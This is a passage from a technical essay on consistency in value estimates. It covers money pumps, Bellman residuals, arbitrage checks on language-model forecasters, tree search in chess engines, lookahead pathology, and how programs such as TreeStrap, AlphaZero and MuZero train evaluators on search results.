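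Another reply is that the rule removes some of the incompleteness it was meant to protect. After giving up the egg, the agent will always refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, as if it preferred the album. Its later choices look more like those of an agent with complete preferences, but this is far from proof that it maximizes expected utility.

An evaluator that gives every state one number has complete and transitive preferences at each moment, so the dispute over completeness doesn't affect it. But the wider criticism also applies to the ticket trades, which show what a trader could do to an agent with two valuations but don't prove that capable systems will have small residuals. A chess engine never sells tickets on its positions, but its inconsistency still matters because it can lead to bad moves. For example, the player at A gives up 0.15 by choosing B, with no trader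 involved.

### Preferences over states and over histories

The classic pump also assumes that an agent moves to a state it prefers whenever it can. Suppose someone prefers New York to Chicago, San Francisco to New York, and Chicago to San Francisco, and travels around the loop forever. If they care only about which city they are in, returning to Chicago leaves them as well off as before.

The traveller loses something only if they also care about money, and then the state has to include money. Being in Chicago with $10 is different from being in Chicago with $7. A traveller who plans ahead can see that three steps, each of them preferred, lead from $10 to $7, and can refuse to take them. Planners also often go through a worse state to reach a better one. On this view, the pump shows that circular preferences are harmful only if we add an assumption about how the agent turns preferences into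 actions.

One answer is to define preferences over whole histories, or over what happens at a fixed time. Someone who likes red shirts on weekdays and green ones at weekends might pay a dollar for each change without losing anything they care about. But if their preferences over shirts for next Monday are circular, a trader can charge them for a series of voucher swaps that leaves them with their original voucher and less money, because every voucher is for the same day.

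Reinforcement learning avoids much of this confusion by separating rewards, values and available actions. If an agent collects a reward of 10 and the episode ends, its value falls from 10 to 0 without any inconsistency. The residual measures only the part of a fall in value that the rewards don't account for. The tickets on A also avoid the problem, because they pay according to a single result at the end of the game.

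### Sure losses in language-model forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure sure losses in language models that forecast real events. They treat a model's probabilities as prices in a prediction market and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. They assume that prices move with each trade, because at fixed prices a trader could repeat a profitable bet without limit.

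For an event and its opposite, with probabilities p and q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which the researchers use as their threshold for a failed check.

One of their ten checks closely resembles the Bellman equation. The expected-evidence check requires that

F(P) = F(P|Q)F(Q) + F(P|not Q)[1 − F(Q)]

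where F is the model's forecast. The chance of P must equal its average chance after learning whether Q happens. If P is winning the game and Q decides the next state, this is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy with no discounting and no reward before the end. The difference is that F(Q) is also a forecast. A failure may therefore come from a bad estimate of what happens next, much as a gap between an evaluator and a learned model may come from either one.

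OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the expected-evidence check on 47% of question sets from forecasting sites and 45% of those based on news articles. Across the models tested, total guaranteed profit had a correlation of 0.62 with forecasting error on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Forecasting error here is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

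The expected-evidence check alone correlated only weakly with accuracy, at 0.20 and −0.11. A check on conditional probabilities correlated much more strongly, at 0.92 and 0.71. It requires the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q given P, to equal the chance of both P and Q. Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that consistency improves forecasts.

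Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, search for the best combination of bets across a set of events. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next return would fall in various ranges. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two combined. A trader who bought a third of a unit on each separate range and sold a third on the combined range would make about 0.011 whatever the stock's return.

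The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Questions linking two stocks made the forecasts less consistent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold. But a forecaster can be perfectly coherent without being accurate, as Andrews and Sarkar point out with the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

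### Does enforcing consistency improve accuracy?

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes a theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues that applies to any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. For every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. This seems to imply that consistency alone leads to better forecasts.

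For example, suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. Changing these to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the total squared error from 0.61 to 0.605 if the event happens, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't. But the guarantee covers only the total, so someone who cares about only one of the forecasts may not benefit. If the event happens, the first forecast gets worse, because it has moved from 0.5 to 0.45.

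Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting forecasts from GPT-4o mini. For each question, they generated related questions, asked the model for forecasts, and replaced the original forecast with the value that a profit-seeking trader would set. They applied this procedure up to four times. The table shows results on the news questions before and after four rounds. Lower numbers are better in every column.

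| Check enforced | Guaranteed profit on that check | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.030 → 0.046 | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.030 → 0.026 | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.030 → 0.017 | 0.185 → 0.173 |

Enforcing the first check made the model less accurate. Consistency improved on four of the other nine checks, but it worsened so much on the remaining five that average inconsistency rose. The other two rows show modest gains in accuracy, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement overall. They also warn that a model trained only to be consistent could pass the checks without forecasting well. For example, a forecast of 50% for every question passes all three checks in the table.

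A newer experiment suggests that the gains depend on how the conflicts are resolved. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation and lowered the Brier score by 2.8%. They then trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together, which lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced violations by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%. A language model with no training for the task removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

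Much of the improvement therefore came from the evidence in the reasoning, which helped the model decide which forecast to change. A Bellman residual does not determine which estimate to change.

Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced guaranteed profits, although the training didn't target them. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes the more direct approach of training a language model against an adversary that searches for new violations. This makes it harder for the model to pass by learning a fixed list of checks.

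### Which faults each test catches

The table compares the tests. "Both valuations" means the agent sometimes uses direct scores and sometimes lookahead. A dash means the fault can't arise when every state or event has a single number. The arbitrage metric can detect a residual only if its questions cover the next step as well as the final result.

| Fault | Classic money pump | Swaps using both valuations | Bellman residual, or tickets using both valuations | Arbitrage metric |
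|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences that run in a circle | Yes | — | — | — |
| Two options that the agent can't rank | Only if it ignores what it has turned down | — | — | — |
| Options with different residuals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with questions about the next step |
| Options with equal, nonzero residuals | No | No | Yes | Yes, with questions about the next step |
| Chances of an event and its opposite that don't add up to 1 | No | No | No | Yes |
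| A score and its lookahead value that are wrong by the same amount | No | No | No | No |

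## How search enforces agreement at the position being searched

An agent trading tickets on A avoids its losses if it works backward from the endings before it buys. Game engines do something similar before each move when they search a tree of possible continuations. Once the search is finished, the values in the tree satisfy the Bellman equation, however inconsistent the evaluator's own scores were. This agreement holds only within the tree, because a search examines a tiny share of the game's states and leaves the evaluator unchanged. Engineers can later use the search results as training labels.

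### What a depth-h search computes

A search of depth h starts from one state, called the root, and lists every state the player can reach in h moves. The evaluator scores these states, called leaves. If a sequence of moves ends early, the search uses the actual result instead. The search then works back to the root, giving each state the highest lookahead value among its actions. In a two-player game, it uses the lowest value on the opponent's turns, because the opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player.

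Every value above the leaves is a one-step lookahead value, so its residual within the tree is zero by construction. Residuals at the leaves may be nonzero, because the search has not expanded those positions.

The root gets the value that h sweeps of value iteration would give it. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that the same search also produces the values of the root's children after h − 1 sweeps, without extra computation. The table shows this for state A in the three-state example, whose true value is 0.45.

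| Search from A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of A | Error at A | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.15 | — |
| Depth 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | B |
| Depth 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | C |

At depth 1, B and C are leaves and keep their raw scores, so the value of A improves but the move is still wrong. At depth 2, the leaves are endings with correct scores, so the value of A and the move are both correct.

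If the evaluator had scored C's ending at 0.25 instead of 0.45, the depth-2 search would have given A a value of 0.30 and chosen B. All the backed-up values would still have agreed with each other, but A's value would have been 0.15 too low.

Agreement inside one tree also doesn't guarantee agreement between two searches. After a depth-1 search from A, the player moves to B, which has a value of 0.50 in that tree. A new depth-1 search from B reaches the ending and returns 0.30. We can treat the evaluator and the search together as one evaluator and measure its consistency. With a depth-1 search at every state, A, B and C get 0.50, 0.30 and 0.45, so the residual at A is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, half the residual without search.

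If the largest residual of the raw scores is e, the largest residual of the depth-h values is at most γʰe. This is because the raw scores and their one-step lookahead values differ by at most e, and each sweep multiplies the largest difference between two tables of values by at most γ.

### How much error reaches the root

The proof that value iteration works also limits the error in the root's value. If every leaf is within η of its true value, then

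error at the root ≤ γʰη

With γ = 0.9, ten levels of search reduce the largest possible error to 35% of its original size. With γ = 0.99, ten levels reduce it only to 90%, and halving it takes 69 levels.

A deep full search is impossible in most games. If each position has 30 legal moves, a tree of depth 4 has 810,000 leaves, and each further level multiplies that number by 30. Engines such as Stockfish therefore skip lines that can't change the choice at the root. Skipping them doesn't change the root's value, but the engine may have only an upper or lower bound on the value of positions where the search stopped early.

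Chess has no discounting, so γʰ equals 1 and the bound guarantees no improvement. Search still helps because some lines reach a checkmate or another certain result, and others reach quieter positions that the evaluator scores more accurately.

We can also bound the player's loss. A depth-h search chooses the greedy move for the values that h − 1 sweeps would produce, and those values are within γʰ⁻¹η of the true values. Substituting this error into Singh and Yee's bound gives a loss of at most 2γʰη/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, searching ten levels instead of one lowers the bound from 198η to 181η.

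These limits describe the worst case. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) measured how much leaf errors worsened search results in a simulated version of drafting, the stage of some team video games when the teams take turns choosing characters. The search used a learned model of each team's chance of winning. Replacing that model with the true values improved the search's results by 1.6 points on average, though the gain was close to zero in some simulated worlds and as high as 6 points in others.

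The evaluator's errors led to worse choices in this game, but they didn't make the search's estimates of its teams systematically too high. A search for high values could inflate its estimates by favoring leaves that the evaluator scores too high. To test for this, the study redrew all the outcomes in a world, refitted the model and searched again. The search's estimate of its teams was 0.6 points below their true value, with an interval from 1.8 below to 0.2 above.

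### Monte Carlo tree search

Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design it follows, use a more selective method called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds the tree one state at a time, over many passes from the root. Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, divide each pass into four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the search picks one move after another until it reaches the edge of the tree.
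2. Expansion: it adds a new state there.
3. Simulation: it estimates the new state's value, either by playing the game out or by using a neural network.
4. Backup: it adds this estimate to the running average of every state on the path back to the root.

The best-known selection rule, UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

average so far + c √(log N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the current state and n is the number of visits to the state that the move leads to. The square root is large for moves that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c controls how much this counts. Promising moves get most of the visits, but the search never abandons the others completely.

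The backup step takes an average, but the Bellman equation for best play requires a maximum, so the values in the tree satisfy the equation only approximately. Suppose a search from A makes ten passes, four through B and six through C. The first visit to B returns its raw score of 0.50 and the other three return 0.30 from its ending, so B averages 0.35. C gets 0.40 once and 0.45 five times, for an average of 0.44. The average over all ten passes is about 0.41, lower than C's 0.44 because it includes the visits to B.

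After 100 passes, with 90 through C, the average at A would be 0.44 and the average at C 0.45. UCT eventually makes nearly all its visits to the best moves, so the averages converge to the true values, but this is guaranteed only in the limit. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) cites a proof by Coquelin and Munos that in the worst case the time needed grows faster than exponentially with tree depth.

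Backing up the maximum would satisfy the equation exactly, but it has the opposite bias. If several moves are equally good and their estimates are noisy, the highest estimate is probably too high. Dam and colleagues propose a compromise, the power mean, which raises each child's average to the power p, takes the weighted average of the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. For the ten passes above, p = 10 gives A a value of 0.42, between the average of 0.41 and the maximum of 0.44.

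### Lookahead as a Newton step

Search improves play enormously in practice, even though the error bounds make a few steps of lookahead look nearly useless when γ is close to 1. AlphaZero, for example, plays far better when it searches than when its network chooses a move without search. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, explains this by interpreting lookahead as a step of Newton's method, a standard way to solve nonlinear equations.

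Newton's method replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at the current guess, solves the equation for that line, and uses the answer as the next guess. The best-play Bellman equation is nonlinear because it contains a maximum. Fixing the greedy action in every state removes the maximum and leaves a linear equation, whose solution is the true value of the greedy policy. One-step lookahead is therefore a Newton step that starts from the evaluator's scores and produces the performance of the player who uses them.

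Bertsekas illustrates this with control problems that have simple formulas. Suppose a controller wants to bring a number x to zero. At each step it pays x² + u² and changes x to x + u, for any u it likes. The lowest possible total cost is K*x², where K* is about 1.618. If the evaluator estimates the future cost as Kx², the Bellman equation becomes

K = 1 + K/(1 + K)

and the greedy choice is u = −Kx/(1 + K).

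Suppose the evaluator's K is 3, nearly double the correct value. The greedy controller then uses u = −0.75x, and its actual cost is 1.667x², 3% above the minimum. The lookahead value at the root is less accurate, at 1.75x². A second step of lookahead starts the Newton step from 1.75, and the resulting controller has a cost of 1.619x², within 0.1% of the minimum.

The method can fail from a bad starting point. With K = 0, the evaluator assigns no cost to future states, so a one-step controller never moves x and keeps incurring cost forever. Two-step lookahead first replaces K = 0 with K = 1, and the resulting controller has a total cost of 1.667x². According to Bertsekas, longer lookahead helps by bringing the starting point into the range where a Newton step works well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise distinguishes the last, greedy step, which is a Newton step,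 from the earlier ones, which are ordinary value iteration.

In problems with a finite number of states and actions and a discount factor below 1, a long enough search always finds an optimal policy, however bad the evaluator is. Eventually the remaining error is smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best, so it can't change the choice.

The Newton reading is less informative about short searches when the actions are discrete. In the three-state game, the Newton step from the evaluator's scores gives A a value of 0.30, the greedy player's real chance of winning. The correct value is 0.45 and the evaluator's original score was 0.60, so the step leaves the size of the error unchanged at 0.15. With two-step lookahead, the result is exactly right.

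### Consistency tests on Leela Chess Zero

In a 2023 study, Fluri and colleagues used forced and recommended moves to test how well a strong engine's searches agree with one another. They ran version 0.29 of Leela Chess Zero on 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games, searching 400 nodes, or positions, for each evaluation.

Evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than each threshold.

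| Test | Nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced move | 400 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Recommended move | 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

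Both tests measure the evaluator and the search together, because each evaluation comes from a separate search. The single-node row, which Fluri and colleagues describe as "no search", comes closest to testing the network alone. Increasing the search from 1 node to 400 cut the share of differences above 0.25 from 11.2% to 0.2%, so most of the engine's consistency on this test comes from search.

Further search reduced failures more slowly. Raising the number of nodes eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, cut failures by a factor of 3 at the lowest threshold and about 6.6 at 0.25. On a log-log plot, the number of failures falls almost in a straight line as the number of nodes grows. If that trend continued, it would take more than 100,000 nodes per evaluation to reduce the share of positions with differences above 0.05 to 1%.

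Forced moves probably failed less often because the two searches overlap so much. When a position has only one legal move, nearly every node in the first search comes after that move, in the part of the tree which the second search also covers.

Fluri and colleagues don't count small changes after a recommended move as failures. They expect the evaluation to drift by around 1/N per half-move (one player's turn) when N half-moves remain, since an evaluation that goes from 0 to 1 over that span has to rise by 1/N per half-move on average. With 40 half-moves left, that is 0.025, half of the table's lowest threshold of 0.05. Drift could account for some of the differences just above 0.05, especially late in a game, but not for those above 0.5.

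At 400 nodes, differences above 0.5 still occur in about 120 positions, or 0.03%. In the most striking case, Black's winning chance fell from 68% to 0%. The engine had recommended moving a rook to e8, which allowed White to force checkmate. The first search missed this, but the search from the next position, one half-move later, found that Black was lost.

Random samples can miss many such failures. In a related test, Fluri and colleagues compared the engine's evaluations of positions without pawns before and after rotating the board, which shouldn't change the evaluation. An evolutionary search for positions where the two evaluations differed found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Fluri and colleagues did not run this kind of targeted search for recommended moves.

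### Tests of other engines

Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, which searches many more positions than Leela but evaluates each one faster and less precisely. They gave it about 81,000 nodes per evaluation, enough to match Leela's playing strength. Its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after the recommended move in 5.1% of positions. This figure isn't directly comparable with Leela's 0.2%, because Stockfish more readily rates positions as certain wins or losses, which makes its changes larger.

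A comparison between two settings of the same Stockfish release is more useful. With a handwritten evaluator instead of its neural network, Stockfish needed about 4.1 million nodes to match Leela, and its rate was then only 1.6%. Cutting the search to 81,000 nodes raised the rate to 4.4%, close to the rate with the neural network. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search affects consistency more than the evaluator's quality does.

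Another group reported in 2023 that Stockfish often evaluates equivalent positions differently. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated and extended that work in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025). One of their checks, like the test on Leela, requires the evaluation to stay about the same after the engine's best move. The original study had searched only 10 half-moves deep on a mixture of real games, puzzles and randomly generated positions. On that mixture, searching to depth 15 or 20 raised the failure rate on the best-move check by an average of 5.9 percentage points, but on positions from real games, searching to depth 20 lowered it by 7.2 points.

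Disagreement doesn't fall steadily with depth, even in a single position. Martin and colleagues took a position from a Magnus Carlsen game, swapped the two sides' pieces and turned the board around, which should change the sign of the evaluation but not its size. The two evaluations agreed, within a tolerance, at every depth from 12 to 19. At depth 20 they were +0.66 and −2.17 pawns. They agreed again at depth 21, disagreed at 22 and 24, and then agreed at every depth from 25 to 30, the deepest search shown.

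Most of these differences arose because Stockfish examines legal moves in a certain order, and transforming the board changes that order, which leads the search down different lines. Martin and colleagues searched a sample of 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every position the checks stopped failing beyond some depth. They conclude that the failures are a normal effect of unfinished search, not a bug. But at least one of the depth-20 evaluations, +0.66 and −2.17, is still misleading to someone who has to act on it.

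Language models that evaluate chess positions without a search program are much less consistent. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 pairs of pawnless positions that differed only by a half-turn of the board. For every model, the two evaluations were within three pawns of each other in at most 10.6% of the pairs. In one position with a single legal move, a deep Stockfish search finds a forced win for Black, but the models' evaluations ranged from equal to a certain win for Black.

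### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Searching deeper usually improves play, but around 1980 Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found artificial games in which it makes play worse, an effect called lookahead pathology. In these games, whether a final position was a win or a loss was independent of its neighbours.

Taking the maximum or minimum of noisy scores can make errors more common. Suppose an evaluator labels each position as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. In a lost position with two moves, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. A one-step search will label the original position as won if the evaluator mislabels either of them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

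Won positions are easier to judge correctly, because the player needs only one good move, so the overall effect of search depends on the mix of won and lost positions. If wins and losses are scattered at random and every level has the same share of each, the player to move wins about 62% of positions. The overall error rate then rises from 10% with no search to 11.7% with one step and 14.1% with two. The bound on the root's error still holds, but it limits only the size of the largest error. A single wrong win/loss label is already the largest possible error, so the bound doesn't limit how often mistakes occur, and search can make them more frequent.

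Nguyen and Ramanujan summarize a 2010 study by Nau and others, which found that pathology is strongest when each position has many moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluator can give only a few different scores. Real games mostly don't meet the second condition, because a winning player usually has several moves that keep the advantage. The 2010 study found pathology in some chess endgames and other subgames, and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, also describes pathology as infrequent in practice.

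Monte Carlo tree search can fail for a different reason. Nguyen and Ramanujan built games in which every won position has at least one winning move, and each of the other moves loses with a fixed probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 1, only one move wins. They ran UCT on 500 games for each combination of settings, using 10 to 100,000 passes, and counted how often it chose a correct first move.

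At a critical rate of 1, larger search budgets led to worse choices in every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the search explored widely. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. Ordinary minimax search also got worse with depth in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more. The simulated evaluator drew its scores from the fine-grained range that Stockfish uses, so search can get worse with depth even when scores aren't coarse.

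They also proved that UCT can fail in this way with a perfect evaluator if the exploration constant c is large enough. The search then spreads its visits almost evenly over the tree, and each move's average depends on the share of won positions below it. When positions have two moves and the critical rate is 1, the difference in this share between a winning first move and a losing one halves at each level. Ten levels further down, the difference is less than 0.1 percentage points, so the averages are almost equal and the choice is close to random.

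A perfect evaluator has zero Bellman residual at every position, and one step of ordinary lookahead would have found the winning move. Averaging the scores inside the tree breaks the Bellman equation there and discards information the scores contained. The proof requires far more exploration than any sensible engine would use, but the experiments showed the same decline with much smaller values of the exploration constant c.

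Chess has some of the conditions under which UCT can get worse with more search. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to estimate which moves throw away an advantage, and found that 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. They did not test whether UCT gets worse with more search in chess. They recommend plotting the quality of UCT's decisions against the amount of search before relying on it.

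## Training the evaluator on search results

A search doesn't change the evaluator, so an engine has to search A again each time it comes up to find out that the score of 0.60 is too high. Training the evaluator on search results makes the correction last. Veness, Silver and colleagues explain in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* that if the scores come to equal the values of a depth-D search, searching k levels with the new evaluator is equivalent to searching k + D levels with the old one.

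Each training position needs a label, which is the number the evaluator's score should move toward. Game programs use very different labels, and some of the strongest don't train the evaluator on search values.

### Two sweeps in the three-state game

The simplest label is the one-step lookahead value. If the evaluator stores a separate score for each state, and each sweep sets every score to its label, training is value iteration. The table shows how this affects the residual at A.

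| | A | B | C | Residual at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| After one sweep | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| After two sweeps | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 |

A needs a second sweep because its first label came from B's old score of 0.50, which the same sweep replaced with 0.30. With one-step labels, agreement spreads backward by one move per sweep, so a game of 80 moves may need 80 sweeps. With labels from depth-10 searches, it may need only eight.

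No program can train on every chess position, so programs train mostly on positions from their own games. In the first game, a greedy player goes from A to B, and training lowers A's score to 0.50 and B's to 0.30. C now scores higher than B, so the player goes there in the second game. A's score drops to 0.40 and C's rises to 0.45. A third game raises A's score to 0.45, which makes the scores consistent.

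This worked only because C's score was high enough for the player to try it. If C had started at 0.20, B would still have looked better after its score fell to 0.30. A's score would have settled at 0.30, and every state the player visited would have had a residual of zero. C's score would have stayed 0.25 too low, and the player would have made the wrong move in every game. Programs guard against this by adding randomness to their moves during training. A depth-2 search from A would also solve the problem here, because it reaches the ending after C and doesn't rely on C's score.

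### Labels from the search tree

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, was the first to train on search values. After each side had made a move, the program searched from the new position and adjusted its score for the earlier one:

score of the position at turn t ← search value of the position at turn t + 1

The arrow means "moves toward". Veness and colleagues say Samuel's program played at the level of a human amateur, and that he limited it by tying the evaluator to the number of pieces on the board instead of the result of the game.

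The chess program KnightCap used a different rule in the late 1990s. A minimax search value is always the score of one particular leaf, the position that ends the best line of play for both sides. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *TDLeaf(lambda)*, trained the score of that leaf:

score of the best leaf at turn t ← search value of the position at turn t + 1

TDLeaf therefore reduces disagreement between successive searches, but it can increase the evaluator's own residual. In the three-state game, a depth-1 search from A has B as its best leaf, at 0.50. The next search, from B, returns 0.30, so TDLeaf lowers B to 0.30. In the following game, TDLeaf raises C to 0.45, and searches from A and C now both return 0.45. But A is never a leaf, so its raw score stays at 0.60 and its residual grows from 0.10 to 0.15. This does no harm as long as the program always searches, because no search uses A's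 raw score.

KnightCap's version also counted the changes between later searches, weighting each further turn 70% as much as the one before. The program began with standard piece values and no other chess knowledge, and played people and programs on an internet chess server. In 308 games its rating rose from 1650 to 2110, about the level of a US master. Baxter and colleagues also tried a version that searched to choose its moves but trained each raw score on the raw scores of later positions. That version gained only 200 points in 300 games.

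TDLeaf needed good starting weights and good opponents. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, KnightCap's rating rose from 1260 to about 1540 in more than 1,000 games. A version that learned from 600 games against itself lost a 100-game match to the version trained against opponents on a server, by 89 points to 11.

Veness and colleagues trace these difficulties to the labels. If the opponent blunders, the next search value jumps, and training wrongly raises the score of the earlier position. KnightCap's developers had to remove such cases from the training data. Each search also trains only one position, although its tree may contain millions. Many of those are unusual positions that rarely come up in games, so their scores stay inaccurate, and an inaccurate score deep in the tree can still change the move chosen at the root.

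Their own method, TreeStrap, trains every position inside the tree on the value that the same search gave it:

score of s ← value of s in the tree, for every position s that the search expanded

The label now assumes best play by both sides, whatever moves the players go on to make. One depth-2 search from A trains A toward 0.45, B toward 0.30 and C toward 0.45, so it corrects B's score even though the player moves to C. When the search skips branches, it may find only a bound on a position's value. TreeStrap then lowers a score above an upper bound, raises a score below a lower bound, and leaves other scores unchanged.

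Veness and colleagues tested these rules in Meep, a chess program whose evaluator was a weighted sum of 1,812 features. Every version started with small random weights and learned only by playing itself. The ratings below come from a tournament of about 16,000 games. The untrained program's rating of 250 is an arbitrary reference point, so the ratings aren't comparable with those of human players.

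| Training method | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| TDLeaf | 1068 |
| Root position only, skipping branches | 1362 |
| TreeStrap, full search | 1807 |
| TreeStrap, skipping branches | 2157 |

The third and last rows use the same kind of search and the same kind of label, so the 795 points between them come from training on the whole tree. Even a lead of 300 to 500 points means winning about 85% to 95% of the time. Against mostly human opponents online, the best self-taught version was rated between 1950 and 2197, which is weak master level.

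### Labels from the final result

AlphaZero abandoned search values as labels for the evaluator. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained one network with two outputs, a value v for the position and a probability p(a) for each move a. For every position in a game, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

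plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the final result of the game, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a. The search results appear only in the second term, which trains the move probabilities.

No term in this formula compares a score with its lookahead value. Training still tends to reduce the residual for the policy that played the games, because the average result from a position is its true value under that policy, and true values satisfy the Bellman equation. Search also affects the evaluator indirectly, by choosing the moves that lead to the results.

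Trained this way, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. In a 100-game match of shogi (Japanese chess), it beat the champion program, Elmo, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

However, final results are noisy labels. In the three-state game, the ending below B is a win 30% of the time. The average of 100 results has a standard error of about 0.046, nearly as large as the residual that one sweep leaves at A. Reducing it to 0.005 takes about 8,400 games, while a single one-step label gives B its exact value. In chess, the noise comes from later mistakes and from the randomness that programs add during training.

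All the positions in a game also share one result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that AlphaZero gets a new move label at every position but only one independent value label per game. The paper proposes starting many training games from later positions so that they end sooner. In Connect Four, this raised the number of finished games per training step from 147 to 323.

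*A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, trains the evaluator on an estimate from the search at each position instead of the final result. This removes most of the noise but adds the search's errors. For example, an evaluator trained on the average from the earlier ten-pass search would learn to score A at 0.41, below its true value of 0.45. *A0C* uses small trees, where many visits are exploratory, so it proposes an estimate other than the visit-weighted average.

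### Rewards plus a later search value

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor at DeepMind, learns its own model of the environment and can handle rewards along the way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, define its label as the next n rewards plus the search value of the position reached after them:

z = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × (search value n steps later)

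In Atari games, n is 10 and γ is 0.997. In board games, the sum runs to the end of the game, so the label is again the final result. MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero and matched it at chess and shogi. It also beat the previous best system on 42 of 57 Atari games.

In Atari, MuZero also samples training positions with probability proportional to the gap between the search value and the label, so it trains most often on positions where the two differ most. By the end of training, the network chose good moves with almost no search, which Schrittwieser and colleagues take as a sign that it had internalized the benefits of search.

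Search values in stored games go out of date as the evaluator improves. MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again with the newest network, but it uses the new results only to train the network's move predictions. Its value target is the sum of the rewards from five steps of play and a value estimate that a recent copy of the network makes without search.

Later systems have tried most of the possible combinations:

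- *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) trains the evaluator directly on each position's own search value in simulated control tasks. This helped prevent overfitting when data were scarce, but with more data, five rewards plus a raw score often worked better.
- *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) drops the final result in Go and uses network scores from about 25 moves later, averaged over four consecutive positions. This reduced overfitting and allowed training on fewer games.
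- *Student of Games* (2021), a system for games such as poker as well as chess, uses both final results and values from fresh searches.
- *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that labels from the search tree sped up early learning in three small environments, but weren't enough without labels from actual play.

Work from 2026 still uses several kinds of label. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) blends search values with observed rewards:

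zₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ) × (search value at t + 1) + λzₜ₊₁]

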